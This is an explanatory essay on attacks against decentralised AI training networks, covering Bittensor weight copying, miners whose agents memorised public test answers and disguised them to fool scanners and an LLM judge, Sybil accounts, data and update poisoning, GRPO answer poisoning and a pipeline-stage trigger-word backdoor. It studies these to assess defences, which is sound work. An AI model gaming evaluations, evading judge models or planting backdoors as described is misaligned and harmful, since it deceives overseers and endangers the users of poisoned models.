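*InfiCoEvalChain* (2026), a framework for testing language models, explains agreement-based pay using the idea of a Schelling point, the choice people make when they have to coordinate without talking, such as meeting under the station clock. If validators can't communicate, the true quality of the work should be the obvious thing for their scores to match. But validators could also match last round's published scores, which are just as obvious and take much less work to find.

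Weight copying exploits this. Suppose the consensus is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and an honest validator's own tests suggest 0.7 and 0.3. The chain clips the 0.3 to 0.2, leaving the validator a total of 0.9. A validator who copies the consensus keeps the full 1.0. Bittensor calls this total validator trust, and a higher total generally brings higher rewards. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that copiers who submitted the stake-weighted median have earned more per token than any single honest validator.

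Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the network's developers, proves a narrower version of this. If miners' rewards stay fixed and β is 1, a validator maximises its income in a single round by reporting the consensus exactly.

Some validators may start copying other validators' scores because they can't get established otherwise. Taostats' *Weight Copying*, a page from a Bittensor data service, notes that miners on some subnets ignore requests from validators with little stake. A new validator there needs good returns to attract delegated stake, but without stake it can't collect the answers it needs to score honestly.

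Copying weakens the evaluation even if the copied scores are honest. If eight out of ten validators copy the other two, the consensus appears to combine ten opinions but contains only two. Copying can also keep the consensus from changing. Suppose copiers hold 55% of the stake and repeat last round's score of 0.2 for a miner who has improved enough to deserve 0.5. The honest validators' 45% is too little to support the higher score, so Yuma clips it to 0.2, and the copiers submit 0.2 again in the next round. Weight copying counts as a new threat here because it depends on scores being public and on validators being paid to match them.

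### What delay can and cannot do

Commit–reveal leaves a copier with only old scores, which miss the consensus and earn less where miners improve quickly.

In the version that uses hashes, identical scores produce identical hashes, so a copier could keep a list of known scores and their hashes and recognise a repeated score before its owner reveals it. Opentensor's paper therefore adds a random number to each message before hashing. *MAGNET* does the same for evaluation results, and slashes participants whose revealed result does not match the hash.

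Opentensor tested the effect of delay with past data from 30 subnets. It added a simulated validator that held 5% of the stake in each subnet and always submitted the latest consensus it could see. In 20 subnets, a long enough delay made this copier earn less per token than the median validator. The delay needed ranged from 1.2 to almost 23 hours. In the other ten, none of the delays tested was long enough.

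Copying can still be worthwhile for a validator that earns less than the median. By default, a validator keeps 18% of its delegators' earnings, so a copier would do better by delegating its stake instead only if its earnings fell to 82% of the median. Copiers' earnings didn't fall that far in any of the 30 subnets.

More recent evidence is thin. In August 2025, TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quoted a staking company's claim that the gap in returns between copiers and other validators had become negligible. The company credited both its own balancing system and the protocol's defences. The quoted statement gives no figures, and the company sells a service that steers clients away from copiers. Even if returns were equal, copiers would profit more because they don't pay for testing. The article also predicted that newer versions of commit–reveal and Yuma would become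 the default for new subnets, but Bittensor's documentation from August 2026 still lists commit–reveal as off by default.

Delay does not prevent copying when scores barely change, and Bittensor concedes that nothing can. For subnets whose scores change only about once a week, it suggests Liquid Alpha 2, a setting that can help remove copiers.

The formula also implies that validators who submit old scores lose money only if those scores differ from the consensus. If copiers hold more than half of the stake and all submit the same old scores, those scores are the consensus, and the honest validators lose money for disagreeing.

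Delay can also harm new miners. The network removes weak miners but protects new ones for a period. If this period is shorter than the delay, a good new miner can lose its place before any of its scores count.

For work with no correct answer, Opentensor proposes peer prediction, which pays validators according to how their reports relate to one another. One version pays two validators for how much their scores agree on a task they both scored, minus how much their scores agree on different tasks. A validator who gives every miner the same score gains nothing, because its agreement is the same in both cases. The reports would still have to stay secret until everyone has submitted, since a validator who could see another's report could copy its scores on the shared task. Yuma's published formulas don't include this subtraction.

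### Validators who favour their own miners

Clipping limits what a validator gains by inflating the scores of miners it owns, but it doesn't help when a validator leaks the test questions to its miner in advance. The miner then performs well for everybody who asks those questions, so the other validators also score it highly in good faith, and the high scores aren't clipped.

Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)*, last edited in March 2026, shows which abuses worry the community, although it names no offenders. It tells subnet owners not to collude with selected miners, not to mine their own subnets in ways that undermine fair competition, and not to run private servers that decide the scores. An owner with such a server could control scoring without buying a majority of the stake, because the validators would pass on the server's scores.

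Validators enforce these norms by burning rewards. They give all their weight to the subnet owner's account, and the chain destroys the miners' rewards instead of paying the owner. According to the draft, once enough stake joins in, the remaining validators have to follow or lose income. The draft presents this as an advantage, since not every validator has to care about policing. But if the majority were wrong, a validator who believed the subnet was honest and kept scoring its miners would still be paid less.

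Burning has become common, though not necessarily as a punishment. The trading firm FalconX reports in *State of Bittensor* that 67 of 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of miners' rewards on 16 April 2026, so even good scores earned miners almost nothing in those subnets. FalconX points to another motive for burning, which is that subnets can benefit when miners have fewer tokens to sell.

### Miners who learn the test

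Honest validators can still test for the wrong thing. Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* describes this problem on ORO, a Bittensor subnet that pays for AI shopping agents. Within weeks, agents that did no shopping led the rankings. They recognised the public test questions and returned stored product numbers, scoring above 90%. When the developers began scanning for stored answers, some miners disguised the numbers with a simple cipher. Others planted keywords from the test in their agents' instructions.

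ORO then split the contest into two stages. Agents first have to pass the public test, and those that qualify face new problems in a daily race. A separate language model reads their reasoning and lowers the score if the reasoning looks empty or fake. Schilbe reports that after three races, agents that did well in the first stage generally did well on the hidden problems too, and that the developers caught and removed some cheats during the races.

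The evidence covers only three races and comes from the people who built the system. Miners can learn to satisfy the language model that judges reasoning, for example by writing plausible steps around a stored answer. Schilbe says that no validator has seen the hidden problems before the race. This protects against leaks by validators, but everyone must still trust whoever writes the problems. That is hard to reconcile with the code of conduct, under which outsiders should be able to run the evaluation independently of the owner.

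Other subnets have had similar problems. TAO Daily's *Ridges x Subnet Summer* reports that Ridges, another subnet where miners compete to build agents, planned to move away from fixed public datasets because miners could tailor their agents to them. In 2026, TAO Daily's *Bittensor Subnet 46 RESI Deep Dive* described how the subnet RESI switched off miners' rewards while it repaired an exploited scoring system, but didn't explain the exploit. Companies have long had models that do well on a benchmark and badly in use. An open network amplifies this threat because a better test score earns tokens straight away and strangers around the world can look for the shortcut.

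Validators can score training work with a test that is harder to memorise. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the scoring system of the Templar subnet. A validator measures the model's error on a random sample of text, applies a miner's update, and measures again. The larger the drop in error, the better the miner ranks. Updates are visible to everyone, so a miner could copy someone else's or submit the same one from several accounts. Gauntlet therefore gives each miner its own portion of data and checks whether the update reduces error more on that portion than on random text. A copied update should show no such advantage over time.

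Templar used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters that scored close to a conventionally trained model on three standard tests. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports using the same basic method to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Both runs show that paid strangers can train a working model together, but neither was a controlled test of cheating. The 2025 paper simulated a miner that trained on extra data and one that had fallen out of step, but not a deliberate copier. Lidin and colleagues also acknowledge that some malicious behaviour could escape the scoring.

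In the 2025 design, Yuma combined several validators' scores to decide the miners' pay, but the validator with the most stake alone supplied the list of miners whose updates entered the model. Whoever controlled that validator could keep good updates out or let bad ones in without the support of any other validator.

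## Models of fake identities, penalties and copied tasks

Gauntlet checks for identical updates from several accounts because each account could otherwise earn its own reward. Fake accounts can also be used to claim graphics processors that don't exist or to collect parts of a model that the network is designed to keep separate. Earning extra rewards is the easiest of these uses to model because it depends on only a few numbers.

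### What extra accounts earn

Suppose the housing charity's training job has n honest participants, and an attacker joins with K fake accounts. If the network splits the reward equally among accounts, the attacker's share is

K / (K + n)

If the network pays each account in proportion to a quality score, the share also depends on the fakes' score, Qs, and the honest participants' average score, Qh:

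K·Qs / (K·Qs + n·Qh)

*Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) derives both formulas for federated learning with blockchain payments. Its example has 20 honest participants who score 75 on average, and fake identities that score 50.

| Fake accounts | Attacker's share, equal split | Attacker's share, weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
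| 5 | 20.0% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 25.0% |

Quality weighting makes fake accounts less profitable, but an attacker still earns more by adding more of them. The attacker needs 20 fake accounts to collect half of the reward under an equal split, and 30 under quality weighting. If a reward of 1,000 tokens is split equally, the first fake account earns 48 tokens and the tenth adds 23. The attacker gains by adding accounts until the next one would cost more than it earns.

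Both formulas assume that every account puts up the same stake, so ten fake accounts require ten times the stake of one. They also score each fake account separately, even if all ten submit the same work.

### Why hiding scores helps fake accounts

A public quality score can reveal something about a participant's private data. Sendros and colleagues built two smart contracts to compare publishing scores with keeping them secret. The first publishes every score and pays in proportion to it. In the second, participants keep their scores secret and submit a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that their score has reached a pass mark, which reveals nothing else. Because the contract doesn't receive the score itself, it pays everyone who passes the same amount if their stakes are equal.

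Hiding the scores therefore replaces the quality formula with the equal split. The paper's theorem compares the two for accounts that have equal stakes and reach the pass mark. The attacker earns more under hidden scores if

K / (K + n) > K·Qs / (K·Qs + n·Qh)

Multiplying out and cancelling common terms leaves Qh > Qs. Hidden scores therefore favour the attacker exactly when honest participants do better work than the fake ones. One would expect honest participants to do better work in a working network.

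Some of the paper's figures are slightly off. It gives the attacker's quality-weighted share as 3.3% with one fake identity and 25.4% with ten, but its own formulas give 3.2% and 25.0%. Hiding scores multiplies the single fake's share by 1.5 by its formulas, not by 1.4 as printed. The theorem doesn't depend on these figures.

The theorem is simple algebra and applies only to fakes that pass. A fake that scores 40 against a pass mark of 50 earns nothing from the private contract but would get 2.6% of the reward under the public formula. A network could pay by a few broad quality bands, which would recover some of the difference but give up some privacy. Full quality weighting is hard to combine with secrecy because anyone could work out the scores from public payments.

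Sendros and colleagues also ran both contracts while 30 participants trained a small model to recognise handwritten digits. Five were free-riders, of whom two sent zeros, two sent random noise and one sent old updates again. Over three runs, the five collected on average 10.3% of the reward under public scores and 24.5% under hidden scores. An equal split among all participants would have given them 16.7%. None of the five was a clone of another, so the experiment does not test the formula for fake accounts.

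Much of the damage came from a flaw in the quality score. The score measured how closely a participant's update pointed in the same direction as the average of all updates, and the average included the participant's own. With ten participants per round, random noise therefore scored roughly

(size of the noise) / (10 × size of the average update)

Honest updates shrink as a model nears the end of its training, but the size of the noise stayed at about 2.1. Once the average had shrunk to 0.42, the noise scored 2.1 / 4.2 = 0.5, the pass mark. In one run, the honest participants' mean score fell from 72 in the first five rounds to 28 in the last five, while the noise's mean score rose from 6 to 49. In the last four rounds, only noise senders passed, and they took the whole reward. Comparing each update with the average of the others would fix the score, but the theorem would still hold.

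Sendros and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the private contract, which is that nothing ties the proof to the score the coordinator calculated. A participant could in principle invent a passing score and produce a valid proof for it. The coordinator could close the gap by signing each score.

### When a penalty deters cheating

Networks can also try to make cheating expensive. *MAGNET* gives a condition under which a participant who cares only about profit should stay honest:

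s·B + γR / (1 − γ) > G

B is the participant's bond, and s is the fraction of it that the network confiscates, from 10% to 100% depending on the offence. R is the reward the participant would have earned in each later round. γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the participant values a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. G is the one-time gain from cheating. In words, the confiscated part of the bond plus the forfeited future rewards must exceed the gain.

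Suppose a miner has posted a bond of 1,000 tokens, and the network slashes half of it if the miner claims work it never did. The miner earns 10 tokens a round and has a γ of 0.95, so its future rewards are worth 0.95 × 10 / 0.05 = 190 tokens today. Cheating would cost it 500 + 190 = 690 tokens. If the false claim brings in 400, the miner should stay honest.

This condition leaves out the chance that cheating goes undetected. If the network catches only some cheaters, and a cheater keeps the gain either way, the expected loss is 690 multiplied by the probability of detection. In this example, cheating is profitable when that probability is below 58%.

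| Chance of detection | Expected loss, in tokens | Does a gain of 400 tempt the miner? | Bond needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 690 | No | 420 |
| 50% | 345 | Yes | 1,220 |
| 25% | 173 | Yes | 2,820 |
| 10% | 69 | Yes | 7,620 |

Low detection rates are plausible for AI work, since validators often check only samples of it. A larger bond can make up for this in theory, but it also makes wrongful convictions more expensive. With a bond of 7,620 tokens, each conviction costs the miner 4,000. If the network wrongly convicted an honest miner in 1% of rounds, the miner would lose an average of 40 tokens a round while earning 10, so honest miners would leave.

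*MAGNET* explicitly assumes that participants want profit, that the bond is large enough to matter, and that the network identifies misbehaviour correctly, which depends on a panel of notaries who settle disputes. The profit assumption fails for a rival who wants to ruin the charity's model, because that rival's gain comes from outside the network and could be far larger than any bond.

The forfeited rewards count as a loss only if a ban lasts. If a banned miner can return under a new account the next day, it loses little more than its 500-token bond. The network would then have to catch at least 80% of such cheats, up from 58%.

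The token must also keep its value after the attack, an assumption that *MAGNET* does not list. Suppose each token is worth a dollar, the miner receives its 400 in dollars, and news of the fraud halves the token's price. The bond and future rewards are then worth $345 together, so cheating pays even if detection is certain. An attacker who has bet on the price falling gains even more.

Bonds also raise the cost of fake accounts. *MAGNET* argues that splitting one participant into k accounts requires k bonds and earns nothing extra, because the network pays in proportion to measured contribution. The attacker loses the bonds only if the network slashes them, so their main cost is the return the money could have earned elsewhere.

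The argument also requires the k contributions to add up to no more than the original one. This condition fails if ten accounts can submit the same update and each receive a score. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) proposes measuring novelty on the participants' combined update. The network would record the directions in which earlier updates had moved the model, and pay only for movement in a new direction. Splitting an update among 100 accounts would leave the combined novelty unchanged, and resending an old update would score zero. Random noise also points in new directions, so the network would still need a separate test of quality. Onobhayedo and Oamen have not built the design.

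### Stake, computing work and reputation

Bonds, proof of work and reputation systems all limit fake accounts. A bond ties up money, proof of work makes each account solve a computing puzzle, and a reputation system gives new accounts little influence until they have done useful work. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the three in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, using 1,000 rented cloud machines in nine regions. The machines voted on whether to accept new versions of a jointly trained image model.

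In their reputation system, every account has a count of good results, a, and a count of bad results, b. Both start at 1, and the account's reputation is

r = a / (a + b)

At least three evaluators decide by majority vote whether an account's update improved the model on a public test set. After each round, the system multiplies the account's counts of helpful and unhelpful updates by 0.95, so that old evidence fades, and adds 1 to the count that matches the vote. A new account has a reputation of 0.5, and a proven one had more than 0.85 in the experiment.

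Jia and colleagues then added 300 fake accounts and measured how often the network correctly accepted or rejected a model, judged by the test data. Reputation-weighted voting was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for proof of work and 47.6% for stake.

These gaps probably depend a lot on how the researchers configured the alternatives to their own system. The proof-of-work puzzle took five seconds of processor time, so an attacker could create all 300 accounts in 25 minutes on one processor. Votes in the stake system depended on an initial stake that was never reduced for bad behaviour, so the comparison left out slashing, the main reason for using stake.

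The size of the attack doesn't explain the gaps either. Jia and colleagues describe the 300 fakes as 30% of the network, but 300 out of 1,300 is 23%. Accepting a model took 67% of the voting weight. If all accounts had equal weight, the fakes could block a good model only if about 13% of the honest machines also voted against it. With reputation weights of 0.5 for each fake and 0.85 for each honest machine, they would need about 21%. Reputation therefore lets the network tolerate somewhat more wrong votes from honest machines, but that doesn't explain why stake did worse than a coin toss. Jia and colleagues report most results from single runs, without confidence intervals.

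They also leave open the problem of reputation farming, in which an attacker behaves well until its accounts have influence and then uses them to attack. Under their formula, an account with a long perfect record has a reputation close to 1. If it then cheats in every round and the evaluators catch it each time, its reputation after t rounds is about 0.95ᵗ. The account would have a lower reputation than a new account after 14 rounds, and would lose its vote after 24, when its reputation drops below 0.3.

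A reputation system also needs a reliable way to tell good work from bad. Jia and colleagues could check image labels against known answers, but they note that open-ended tasks would need a different kind of judge.

### Detecting accounts that favour one another

In *Fortytwo*, Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025) describe a network for such open-ended work, in which many language models answer the same question and then rank one another's answers. All five researchers work on the project. New participants must correctly answer enough test questions in their chosen field, rather than post money. The network varies the questions so that participants can't memorise them.

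This "proof of capability" excludes accounts that produce only junk. But an operator with one good model can use it to pass the test for many accounts, and each extra account takes only enough computing to answer the questions. The owner of a cryptographic key can also sell it along with its reputation, although Larin and colleagues also argue that reputation can't be bought because it belongs to the key.

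To catch fake accounts that rank one another highly, Fortytwo records how often participant *i* places participant *j* in the top half. By chance, this would happen about half of the time. If the rate c exceeds a threshold, typically 1.2 times the chance level, the network multiplies the weight of that support by

exp(−λ(c − threshold))

λ sets the severity of the penalty and is typically between 10 and 20. With 35 participants, the number Larin and colleagues give for their tests, the threshold is about 62%. If two fakes always placed each other in the top half, a λ of 10 would cut the weight of their support by 98%. If they did so only 60% of the time, they would escape the penalty and still do better than chance.

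The rule could also punish honest participants. If a model gives excellent answers, honest judges should place it in the top half much more than 62% of the time. If they did so 90% of the time, their support would lose 94% of its weight. A better test would compare one participant's rankings of the model with everyone else's, since colluders should favour answers that others don't.

Larin and colleagues write that in their simulations there was no profit in running more than one fake account when λ was above 10 and the entry tests cost far more than day-to-day operation, but they show no data for this. Their formula for the attacker's revenue omits the threshold, so it penalises even the support that accounts would give each other by chance. At a λ of 10, two unconnected accounts would lose more than 99% of their revenue. If the simulations used that formula, they tested a much harsher rule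 than the one the paper proposes for the network.

### Copying a task before its owner can register it

An attacker with few accounts can still steal the reward for proposing a task by front-running a single proposal. Lui and colleagues simulated such attacks on a blockchain that added a block every second and processed transactions in order of fee. Honest proposers paid between 1 and 10 tokens. Some attackers copied proposals exactly, some altered them slightly to avoid duplicate checks, and others tried to predict when hidden proposals would become public. The researchers ran 3,000 tasks per setting with three random seeds.

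| Defence | Attacker finished first | Attacker got paid | Average delay | Transactions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 4.4% | 1.07 seconds | 1.64 |
| Commit–reveal | 0% | 0% | 4.56 seconds | 1.43 |
| Staking | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.02 seconds | 1.47 |
| Community review | 8.3% | 0.2% | 16.76 seconds | 8.57 |

Lui and colleagues don't state what share of the proposers were attackers. The 4.4% depends on their settings, so it can't be used to estimate how often front-running happens on a real network. The comparison between defences is more useful, and a simulation like this can also reveal side effects, such as the extra transactions that community review requires. But simulated attackers use only the tactics programmed into them and can't look for new ways around each defence, as real attackers can.

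The perfect result for commit–reveal follows from its design, but the method adds about 3.5 seconds of delay. That hardly matters for a training job that runs for days, though it could on a network that posts a new task for every user's question.

Staking adds no delay, but its 1.3% figure depends on how the required deposit compares with the attackers' budgets. A wealthy attacker can pay the deposit and keep copying. The deposit may also prevent a charity that owns no tokens from posting a task.

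Under community review, token holders reject duplicates before the network pays any reward. FLock.io, with which several of the researchers are affiliated, uses this kind of defence. Attackers finished first nearly twice as often as with no defence, possibly because the longer process gave them more time to copy, but they almost never got paid. A review that takes less than 17 seconds would have to be largely automated, because people need longer to read a proposal. Reviewers must also recognise the original, even when the copy arrives first. If they vote by account or by stake, an attacker with enough of either could get the copy approved and the charity's proposal rejected as the duplicate.

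## Experiments on poisoning data, updates and shared answers

Attackers who copy a task or run ten accounts usually want the reward, but poisoning attacks target the model itself. The attacker may want the housing charity's model to fail altogether, or to give tenants harmful advice only when a question contains a certain word and answer well otherwise. The method depends on what the attacker can alter in the network: training documents, updates to the model, worked answers that other machines learn from, or some of the model's own layers. Researchers have tested each method in the laboratory, mostly on small models.

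### Poisoned training data

Lui and colleagues planted a backdoor in a small image classifier that sorts greyscale pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a standard research dataset, into ten types of clothing. They stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner of some training pictures and relabelled those pictures as sneakers. The trained model then classified a picture of a shirt correctly, but labelled the same picture a sneaker if the patch was added.

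The researchers poisoned between 0.5% and 5% of the data and compared ordinary training with four defences, running each combination three times. Spectral filtering deletes training pictures that form a suspicious cluster in the model's internal representation. MixUp trains the model on blends of two pictures and their labels, which makes a clear-cut rule such as "patch means sneaker" harder to learn. DP-SGD, a training method designed for privacy, limits the influence of each picture. The fourth defence combines spectral filtering with DP-SGD.

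In DP-SGD, each training step uses the average

(1/n) × (Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

Here n is the number of pictures in the step, gᵢ is the change computed from picture *i*, ‖gᵢ‖ is the size of that change, and C is the cap. One picture can move the average by at most C/n. If k poisoned pictures produce changes that all point in the same direction, they can move it by up to kC/n. The protection should therefore weaken as the attacker adds pictures, and the results fit this pattern.

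| Training method | Attack success at 0.5% poison | At 1% | At 2% | At 5% | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 99.8% | 91–92% |
| Spectral filtering | 95.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 91–92% |
| MixUp | 98.1% | 92.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 92% |
| DP-SGD | 51.3% | 83.4% | 90.4% | 98.0% | 83–85% |
| Filtering and DP-SGD | 87.0% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 88% |

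DP-SGD roughly halved the attack's success at the lowest poison rate and had almost no effect at the highest. It also lowered accuracy by seven or eight percentage points and more than tripled the training time. The filter deleted 1% of the pictures whatever the poison rate. At a 5% poison rate, it could have caught no more than a fifth of the poisoned pictures. At 0.5%, it deleted twice as many pictures as the attacker had poisoned, so at least half of the deleted pictures must have been harmless, and the backdoor still worked almost every time.

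Lui and colleagues blame the filter for the combined defence's poor result. However, the combined runs were also three to four points more accurate than DP-SGD alone, which may mean they used weaker noise. The researchers suggest MixUp could be the practical choice for open networks, but its only clear gain was six points at a single poison rate, which could be chance with three runs per setting.

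The experiment ran on one laptop, with no contributors, validators or payments, so it measures a weakness of machine learning in general. The clean accuracy column matters most to a network. Ordinary training produced a backdoored model that scored very well on normal pictures, so a validator who pays for accuracy would have paid the attacker in full.

Percentages can also mislead for large language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words), giving larger models more text. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly the same. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the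 smallest, so the share of poison it needed was about 43 times lower. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The Fashion-MNIST test could not have shown this because its dataset stayed the same size, so the number and share of poisoned pictures rose together.

This undermines an obvious safeguard, limiting each contributor to a small share of a data network's total. A 1% limit allows an attacker 100 documents in a dataset of 10,000, but 100,000 in a dataset of ten million. The attacker's allowance grows with the dataset, while the number of documents needed to poison a model stays about the same. A fixed limit on documents per account would be better, but an attacker could get around it by opening more accounts.

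If a fairly constant number of documents is enough to poison a model, as Souly and colleagues' result suggests, someone who plants pages on the open web has a better chance against a large commercial model than the older percentage estimates implied. Poisoning is still an amplified threat on an open data network, but the gap between the two settings is smaller than it would be if a company's volume of data protected it.

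### Poisoned updates

Many networks give miners no say over the dataset and collect changes to the model instead. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it might send anything at all, through malice or malfunction. A plain average has no protection against even one such participant. Suppose R participants send updates, the honest ones add up to H, and the attacker wants the average to equal v. It sends

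a = Rv − H

and the average becomes (H + a)/R = v. The attacker has to know or guess H for this to work exactly. A cruder attacker can just send an enormous update and wreck the round.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that one participant can't dominate. The network can take the median of each number separately, or shrink any update above a size limit. Krum, a rule from 2017, gives every update Δᵢ a score based on how far it lies from its nearest neighbours:

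score(i) = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

The sum covers the R − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ, where f is the number of attackers the rule should tolerate. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score. Bulyan, a later rule, repeats this kind of selection several times and then trims extreme values.

These rules treat unusual updates as suspect, even when they are honest. If only one participant in the charity's job has tenancy letters in Welsh, its update may differ from all the others, and Krum could discard it every time. An attacker can also get past the rules by keeping its updates within the normal spread and shifting the model slightly in each round. Lui and colleagues cite studies in which a single compromised participant planted a reliable backdoor, and others in which several colluders overwhelmed the aggregation rule, but they didn't test either attack themselves.

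Any rule that compares updates requires access to them, which conflicts with privacy because an update can reveal the data behind it. Secure aggregation protects privacy by letting participants mask their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat hold the values 4, 5 and 6 and want to add them up. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to their value and the other subtracts. If the secrets are 70 for Ann and Ben, 30 for Ben and Cat, and 20 for Ann and Cat, they send 94, −35 and −44. Nobody can recover the original values from these three numbers alone, but they still add up to 15.

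If Cat's value is 600 instead of 6, she sends 550, which looks no stranger than the other numbers, and the total becomes 609. A median or a Krum score would be useless here because the hidden values don't reveal who the outlier is.

Participants can add a zero-knowledge proof that their value does not exceed a limit. If the limit is 10, a lone attacker could distort the total only slightly. But five colluders could each send 10 to push the total in the same direction, and all their proofs would be valid. Five matching updates would look suspicious if they were visible, but secure aggregation hides them, so it helps colluders more than it helps a lone attacker.

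Lui and colleagues class collusion under secure aggregation as unique to decentralised AI because it has no central coordinator. But secure aggregation is designed to hide individual updates from the server in ordinary federated learning too. The threat fits better among those that decentralisation amplifies, because open membership makes colluding accounts easy to create. The survey lists zero-knowledge proofs and audits that compare several rounds as defences, but its experiments don't cover them.

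A network's designers therefore have to decide whether to guard more against participants who spy on updates or participants who sabotage them. Templar's updates are public, but this exposes little private information because its training text comes from the public web.

### Poisoned answers

Machines can also train a model together by exchanging text. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question. A program scores them, for example by checking the final number in a sum, and training makes the better answers more likely. Answers are far smaller than updates, so exchanging them suits machines with ordinary internet connections.

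Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, published what they believe are the first attacks on this kind of shared training. Two of the three work at Gensyn, a company that is building a decentralised computing network. The attacks exploit the way GRPO assigns credit. If an answer earns a reward r, and the rewards in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ

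Training applies this one number to every token of the answer, so when a correct solution contains a harmful sentence, the model learns both.

The attack is most powerful while the honest models are still bad at the task. Suppose a group contains twelve answers, of which three are the attacker's, correct but poisoned, and nine are honest but wrong. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, μ is 0.25, σ is 0.43, and each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73. If six of the nine honest answers are also correct later in training, each poisoned answer's advantage drops to 0.58. It would be zero if all twelve were correct.

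The attacker's share of the answers matters too. When all the honest answers are wrong and a fraction p of the group is poisoned, the combined pull of the poisoned answers is

p × A = √(p(1 − p))

This is greatest when half of the answers are poisoned, but one fifth is enough for 80% of the maximum.

Blagoev and colleagues used four copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open language model. An attacker controlled one copy, which supplied 25% of the shared answers. The researchers trained the models on school mathematics or coding for 100 rounds and repeated each experiment five times. They then tried two defences, which the table calls the token check and the judge.

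| What the attacker put in its answers | Effect on the honest models | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase before the solution | Almost 100% of answers included it within about 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| The false sum 2 + 2 = 5 (or 2 × 2 = 5) | About 90% success | Failed | Failed until about round 50, after which the models unlearned it |
| Code that loads the attacker's own software library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
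| Needlessly long reasoning | Answers more than doubled in length | Failed | Failed |

The coding attack had the lowest success rate, partly because many solutions didn't need any function from the attacker's library. It may still be the most dangerous, because the library could be harmless during training and its owner could change it after people had begun to run the model's code.

With models of 3 billion parameters, the attacks still exceeded 50% success after 20 rounds, although most took longer to succeed than on the smaller models. The length attack had a greater effect on the larger models, while the coding attack did no better. When all machines answered the same questions, attacks failed if the attacker's share was very low. Lowering that share hardly reduced success when each machine picked its own questions, because the attacker supplied the whole group of answers, including the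 bad ones that made the poisoned ones look good.

Keeping the correct solutions secret from miners did not help either. In that test, the attacker generated many solutions, assumed the most common result was correct, and poisoned a solution that reached it. Penalising the honest models for drifting from their original behaviour also gave little protection and slowed normal learning.

### Filtering the answers

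The token check works only when all participants run the same model. Each machine feeds an incoming answer through its own copy and rejects it if any token was not among the 50 most likely at that point. This catches an irrelevant phrase immediately, but a wrong answer such as "5" after "2 + 2 =" can pass because other digits are also among the 50 most likely tokens. The length attack also passes because the attacker used the longest correct answer from 80 attempts by the real model, so every token came from that model.

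Exact recomputation would be a stricter check. If all machines perform the arithmetic identically and know the random seed behind each answer, they can regenerate the answer and reject any submission that differs. Blagoev and colleagues leave this for later work. The network would also have to assign the seeds, because an attacker who could choose them might try 80 and submit the longest answer.

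For networks with different models, the researchers used a judge, a language model with 14 billion parameters that reads each answer and cancels its reward if anything looks wrong or irrelevant. In a separate test on ready-made answers, the judge accepted 1.5% of those with false sums and 3.8% of those with the irrelevant phrase. But it accepted only 75% of good solutions, so honest miners would have lost a quarter of their rewards. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 96% of good solutions but also 37% of the answers with the phrase, often because it concentrated on the mathematics and ignored the phrase. When the 14-billion-parameter judge gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, it accepted 86% of the answers with the phrase.

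Neither defence can distinguish a maliciously long answer from a thorough one. Blagoev and colleagues recommend a limit on length, which caps the damage but also cuts off legitimate answers to hard questions. The length attack would make the housing charity pay for twice as much computing to give tenants the same advice.

None of these attackers tried to evade the defences. A real one could put instructions to the judge in its answers, or use only tokens in the top 50, so the success rates of the two filters are closer to a best case than to what a network should expect. However, Blagoev and colleagues knew of no active network that paid for this kind of training when they published, so they were testing a design before it was in commercial use. Poisoned answers are an amplified threat because a company that buys worked solutions from contractors has the same weakness in its reward rule,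 but knows who the contractors are.

### A backdoor in one part of the model

A large model may not fit on one miner's machine, so pipeline parallelism splits its layers into stages. Each machine holds one stage, receives intermediate values (activations) from the machine before it, and passes its own results on. During training, correction signals called gradients travel in the opposite direction. A machine in the middle never sees the question or the answer in plain text, but it could still do harm.

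*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack by a participant who controlled only part of the model and could not touch the training data. The model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, was divided into four stages of four layers each, and the attacker controlled the second stage. The honest participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance.

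Before the joint training, the attacker took the public base model and trained a private copy to comply with harmful requests if they ended with a secret trigger word. The attacker changed only the layers of the second stage. The numerical differences between these layers and the originals encoded the backdoor. During the joint training, the attacker added these differences to its own stage in ten small instalments.

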